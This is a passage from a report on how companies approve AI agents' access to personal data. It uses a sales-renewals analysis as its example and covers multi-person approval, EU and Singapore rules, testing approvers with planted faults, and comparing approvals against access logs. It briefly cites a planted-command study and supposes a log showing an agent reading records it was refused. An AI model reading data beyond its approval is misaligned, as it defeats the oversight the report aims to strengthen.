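In the staged renewals run, the sales head refused to let the agent read absence records. Even if the sales head had agreed, that should not have been enough, because the records belong to the personnel department, which keeps them to manage leave and pay. The sales head was also not a neutral judge, because an analysis that blames or clears two account managers reflects on the sales head, who supervises them. No one person knows enough to make the whole decision well, although having a single approver is simpler.

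### Dividing the decision

A company can give each part of the decision to someone who knows about it.

| Approver | What they judge | A question in the renewals task | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business approver (the sales head) | Purpose, need and recipients | Do all four directors need the summary? | What a join could reveal |
| Data owner (for staff records, the head of personnel) | How sensitive the data is | Could absence dates show that someone was ill? | Whether the sales question is worth asking |
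| Technical reviewer (a data engineer) | Whether the plan and permissions match the request | Can the agent's credential send email to anyone else? | How a customer or colleague would react |
| Privacy officer | Whether the use is lawful | May the company use leave records to explain lost sales? | Whether a query does what its description states |

A task often uses data from several owners. In the renewals run, the sales department owns the contracts, customer support owns the tickets and call transcripts, and personnel owns the absence records. Each owner should be able to refuse access to their own data, but not approve access to anyone else's.

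In Europe, it is safer for the privacy officer to advise on which records a sales analysis may use, and for a manager to decide and to record any reason for not following the advice. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, an official data protection officer advises the company and monitors its compliance, and must not have other duties that conflict with these tasks. An officer who chose the records would later have to check their own decision.

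Some business approvers can set technical limits without help. IMDA's framework describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the largest total it may pay. The director can do this because payroll is a closed task that repeats every month. For the renewals analysis, an engineer would have to turn the sales head's wishes into technical limits, and do so again whenever the agent asked for a new source.

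### When several approvers are worth the trouble

Requiring four approvers for every task would bring back the problem of too many requests. Dayos, an automation company described in the same framework, sorted its IT support tickets by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, though a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

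Suppose a company sorted 100 data analyses in the same proportions. It could run 60 on templates, send 30 to a business approver alone, and send ten to all four people:

30 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 70 decisions

If all four people approved every task, they would make 400 approvals. The real proportions would differ, because data analyses are not IT tickets. A company would also have to count disclosures as irreversible mistakes.

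Requiring several approvers seems justified when a task concerns identifiable employees, combines data from different owners, or sends results outside the company. The renewals analysis does not need all four people while it uses only contracts and payment records, but it needs them once the agent asks for absence records.

More approvers do not always catch more. Suppose one person working alone would catch 60% of faulty requests. If a second person looks just as hard, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch:

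1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84%

But each may look less closely because the other will check too. If this lowers each person's catch rate to 35%, the pair catches:

1 − (0.65 × 0.65) ≈ 58%

That is slightly worse than one careful person, and costs more. These rates are invented, but psychologists have long known that people often do less when they share responsibility. Approvers may also make the same mistakes, as happened in Anthropic's planted-command study, where the testers stopped little that the software had missed.

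According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's 2024 AI Act bars a company from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation is a good rule for data requests too, with each approver answering their own question before seeing the others' answers.

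Someone also has to check that the approvers' answers fit together. The head of personnel might agree to share absence dates, assuming the engineer will remove names, while the engineer leaves the names in because personnel did not object. One named person, probably the business approver, should confirm that the agent's permissions reflect every condition.

### What the AI Act covers, and when

The Act's rules on human oversight cover only "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and systems in regulated products, which fall under Annex I. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market on those dates is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities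 must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Article 14 mainly concerns how providers build these systems. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Except for biometric identification, the article does not require anyone to approve an action before the system takes it.

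Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Annex III, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not list tools for analysing sales, but it does list systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The renewals agent comes close to doing this when it matches lost accounts with the managers who handled them.

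The examples in the European Commission's *Employment* suggest where the category's boundary lies. Software that tracks parcels to find delivery errors is outside the category, because any monitoring of couriers is incidental. Software that scores a law firm's associates on billing hours and email habits, then uses the score to allocate work, falls within it. An agent that comes across account managers' names while reading tickets looks more like the parcel tracker. If the company used the agent to compare how well the managers kept their customers, it would look more like the law firm's software.

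The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but the exemption probably would not apply here. According to *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate them automatically.

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, while the sales head approves one task at a time. A company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's legal duties as well as its own. It is unclear whether a single analysis would count as a new purpose, but a monthly comparison of account managers might. Neither the sales head nor the engineer is likely to notice this, which is a good reason to show requests for staff data to someone who knows the law.

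One duty in the Act already applies to ordinary agents. Companies must take measures to help staff who work with AI learn enough about it. Before the July amendment, companies had to ensure that those staff knew enough. The European Union says the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms.

### What data protection law already requires

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers the renewals analysis whenever the agent uses data about identifiable people, including named contacts at business customers. Two of its principles matter most here. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in incompatible ways. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.

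The company has to make these judgements and be able to show that it complied. The European Commission gives the example of a car-sharing service, which may need a customer's name, address and credit card number, and perhaps information about a disability, but not their racial origin.

Purpose limitation is a serious obstacle to using the absence records. The company collected them to manage leave and pay, and explaining a fall in sales is a different purpose. The new purpose can still be compatible with the original one, depending on factors such as how closely the two are connected, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the people concerned. All three factors count against using absence records, and the law protects health data especially strictly. Support tickets are easier to justify, since a customer who complains might expect the company to look into why customers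 are unhappy.

Data minimisation is harder to apply to an open-ended analysis, because nobody knows at the start which data will be necessary. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber recommends assessing every field an agent can reach before the company deploys it, and recording the decision. For example, a purchasing agent might need only a supplier's risk score, not its whole litigation file. This approach works well for a support agent that answers the same kinds of question every day. For the renewals task, the company would have to decide whether to allow the call transcripts before anyone knew whether the tickets were enough.

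Approval in stages seems to fit the principle better, because the company decides on each source once there is evidence that the analysis needs it. The record of those decisions would also help the company show that it complied.

The GDPR may change. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on amendments in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin only when Parliament has agreed its own position, so the existing rules still apply. None of the changes listed in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* directly concerns purpose limitation or data minimisation.

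### What Singapore advises

Singapore's framework for agentic AI deals with approval in much more detail than either European law, but it is not a law. The digital ministry (MDDI) describes it as guidance for organisations in its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

IMDA recommends requiring approval for unusual behaviour as well as for high-stakes or irreversible actions. One of its examples is an agent that opens a database outside the scope of its work. That would cover the renewals agent when it moves from customer records to the personnel system, even though it would only read data there.

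The form of the approval should depend on the decision. A person can accept or reject a request to open a database, but letting them edit a plan may be more useful than only letting them accept or reject it. For high-risk actions, a company can require approvers to write down their reasons. If nobody is available to approve a request, the system should refuse it.

The framework's examples do not always suit data analysis. Tencent's coding agent, for example, can read files without approval but must ask before changing them. Under that rule, most of the important decisions in the renewals task would not need approval.

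### Whether an approver must understand the scope

None of these texts requires the person who approves a task to understand which data it will touch.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it asks about people's understanding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits |
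| AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | Overseers must have the necessary competence and training |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding now | Companies must support their staff's knowledge of AI |
| GDPR, Article 5 | Binding now | Nothing about approvers, but the company must limit the data to what the purpose requires |
| Singapore's framework | Advice | Approvers should have the expertise to evaluate what the agent does |

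An approver can understand a system without understanding a particular task. The sales head could complete a good course on what data agents do and where they fail and still not know that this analysis will open call transcripts. A regulator might argue that an overseer who cannot judge the scope of a task lacks the "necessary competence", but Article 26 does not define the term.

In practice, the GDPR comes closer to requiring that someone judge the scope of a task. If the company has to limit the data to what is necessary, somebody there has to know what the agent reads. That person could be the engineer or the data owner. If the company has only the sales head's approval, based on one sentence, it would find it hard to show that anyone made that judgement.

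### Blame without control

Suppose a director forwards the renewals summary, and the account manager who was away in February complains. The company looks up who approved the analysis and finds a clear decision by the sales head. The record probably does not show who designed a request form with room for one sentence, or who gave the agent a credential that could open the personnel system.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argued in 2019 that a person in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Elish writes that this person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails. This can happen by accident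 or by design, and it protects the system and the people who built it.

The column also mentions a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. When so many people make the same mistake, blaming individuals does little to prevent the next one. Blaming individual approvers likewise does little, given how many excessive requests people accepted in the experiments described earlier.

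Elish's argument has limits in this case. The sales head could have refused, or asked what data the agent would use, and a manager who approves forty requests without reading any of them deserves some of the blame. How much blame seems to depend on what the request contained and what the approver could change. Holding the sales head responsible for accepting the use of absence records would be fair if the request mentioned them in its headline, but less fair if they appeared in the fourth row of a request that arrived with 39 others.

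A more detailed request could make the problem worse if a company writes it to protect itself. A list of every table and permission would let the company say later that it had told the sales head everything, even though the sales head could not have understood the list.

Approval does not transfer the company's legal duties to the approver. Under the GDPR, the company normally answers to the regulator for a sales analysis, whoever approved it. The sales head mostly risks internal consequences, such as a warning or a lost promotion. A company can reduce that risk by recording what each approver saw and which question they answered. It should also let people decline the role, because automatic assignment, as with Microsoft's sponsors, can make a person responsible for an agent they have never looked at.

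### What older approval systems suggest

Managers' periodic reviews of staff access give a rough idea of how badly approval can work. If the two figures cited earlier, 22.8% of rights excessive and 1.2% revoked, applied to one company with 1,000 access rights, 228 would be excessive and the reviewers would revoke 12. Even if all 12 were excessive, the catch rate would be:

12 ÷ 228 ≈ 5%

The two figures come from different organisations, so this is only an illustration. The comparison with agents holds in some ways, because in both cases managers judge access they do not use themselves, rely on descriptions they may not understand, and often have many decisions to make.

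But a reviewer who does nothing leaves a colleague's access in place, whereas an agent gets no access until someone approves it. It is also easier to refuse new access than to take away access that a colleague may be using. For both reasons, approvers of new tasks should do better than 5%. These advantages would disappear if a company gave its agents lasting permissions that managers reviewed once a year, which is a good reason to let each grant expire.

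Data-access committees make a decision more like the one about renewals. Research institutions that hold health or genetic data often let outside scientists use it only after such a committee approves. The scientists describe a planned study in words, and the committee compares it with what the people in the data consented to. Committees often include scientists and people who know the law or research ethics, so they already divide the judgement according to what each member knows.

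They also have advantages that a sales head lacks. A committee can take weeks over an application, and the scientists' institution usually signs an agreement about how they will use the data. The terms of consent also give the committee a fixed standard to apply. A company could easily create a similar standard by having each data owner write down what their data is for. A note that absence records are "for leave and pay only" would have settled the sales head's hardest decision.

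### Why an approval rate shows nothing

Companies usually know how many requests their approvers accept, but that number doesn't measure how careful the approvers are. Suppose two managers each receive the same 100 requests, five of which they should refuse. If the first refuses exactly those five and the second refuses five harmless ones instead, both have an approval rate of 95%, even though the second manager approved all five bad requests.

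IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. It warns that a low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping and short response times may indicate fatigue. Both can also mean that the requests have improved. If a team starts using a better form and stops asking for data it doesn't need, its approvers should refuse less and answer faster. These figures help a company decide which approvers to test first, but it can't interpret them without knowing how many requests were bad.

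Rewarding managers for refusing more would not help, because a manager can easily raise that figure by refusing harmless requests.

### Planting faulty requests

A company can find out what its approvers miss by sending them requests with faults that it has put there itself. A test for the renewals analysis and similar tasks could work like this:

1. A data specialist takes real requests from the past and adds one fault to each. The fault might be a source that the question does not need, a recipient with no reason to see the result, customers from every region when the question concerns one, or a combination that would identify an employee.
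2. A second person, who has not seen the list of faults, reads the requests and marks what they would refuse. If the two disagree about whether something is a fault, they leave that request out.
3. The company mixes the faulty requests with ordinary ones, and includes some that the same two people have agreed are sound.
4. Approvers decide as usual. The system recognises the planted requests and grants no access even if someone approves them.
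5. The company counts the faults that approvers refused or narrowed, and the sound requests that they refused.

The second step is necessary because a fault is often a matter of opinion, as with the phone call to the airport in Yan's experiment.

The company should also record why an approver refused. If the sales head rejects a request because the deadline is inconvenient, without noticing that the request includes everyone's pay, the refusal should not count as a catch.

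Counting wrongful refusals keeps the catch rate from being misleading, because an approver who refuses every request catches every fault but also stops every useful analysis. If the sales head catches 12 of 20 faulty requests and refuses 3 of 20 sound ones, the catch rate is 60% and the wrongful refusal rate is 15%.

Requests with planted faults should be rare, because people look harder when they expect a test, but this makes testing slow. If one request in 20 has a planted fault and the sales head handles eight requests a week, it takes 400 requests, or 50 weeks, to reach 20 faults. Ten managers could reach the same number in five weeks, but the result would describe the group rather than any one manager.

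That may be an advantage, because Mitchell and colleagues warned that managers could misuse this kind of monitoring to judge performance, and a group result is harder to use against an individual. The company should tell approvers that it runs such tests, but not when, and should show them the faults afterwards. IMDA recommends training approvers to recognise how agents commonly fail, and a fault they have just missed is a good example to learn from.

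### How little twenty faults can show

Approvers who catch 12 of 20 planted faults might not catch 60% of all such faults. They might have had a good week, or those 20 faults might have been unusually easy. A 95% confidence interval allows for the first possibility. It is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests.

One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of faults n and the constant z = 1.96:

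Centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.6 and n = 20, the centre is 0.584 and the margin is 0.197, so the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The approvers may catch fewer than half of the faults or more than three quarters of them.

| Faults caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
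| 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |

Suppose the company introduces a new request form and the number of faults caught rises from 12 to 15. The first two intervals overlap so much that the improvement could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 75%, the company would need to plant about 150 faults with each form. Only a large organisation could plant that many without its approvers noticing.

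Even a small test can show that approvers miss most faults. If they catch two of 20, their true catch rate is probably below 30%, and the company should change the process without waiting for more data.

The formula assumes that the faults are independent trials. If ten managers see two faults each and one of them approves everything, both of that manager's misses have the same cause, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives. The formula also can't correct for planted faults that are easier to spot than real ones. A planted request for everyone's pay is a much weaker test than a planted request for the table that links customers to account managers.

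### Comparing the approval with the log

Planted requests test only the approver. To check whether the agent stayed within the approved scope, the company can compare that scope with the database's log of what the agent read.

| In the approval | In the log | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent kept to the approval, though the approval may have been a mistake |
| Yes | No | The request may have been wider than the task needed |
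| No | Yes | The technical limits failed, whatever the approver decided |

The middle row is easy to overlook because nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the sales head approved access to 2,300 support tickets but, according to the log, the agent opened only the 410 from lost customers. The next renewals request could start with lost customers' tickets and add the others only if the agent needs a comparison. If this happened in most analyses, the company would learn that its requesters routinely ask for too much data, even if its approvers had never refused a request.

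The last row also protects the approver. If the log shows that the agent read absence records after the sales head refused access to them, the company has to look for the fault in its own systems.

To make the comparison, the log has to record the tables, the columns and the people whose data the agent read, as well as the time and the task. A log that records only "database read" would match almost any approval. The log should not copy the data itself, because a log full of call transcripts would need as much protection as the transcripts. For high-risk systems, Article 26 will require companies to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise. Webber suggests keeping an agent's data for only a short time, often about 30 days. A company can do both if the log records, for example, that the agent read 84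 customers' transcripts on Tuesday, without repeating what the customers said.
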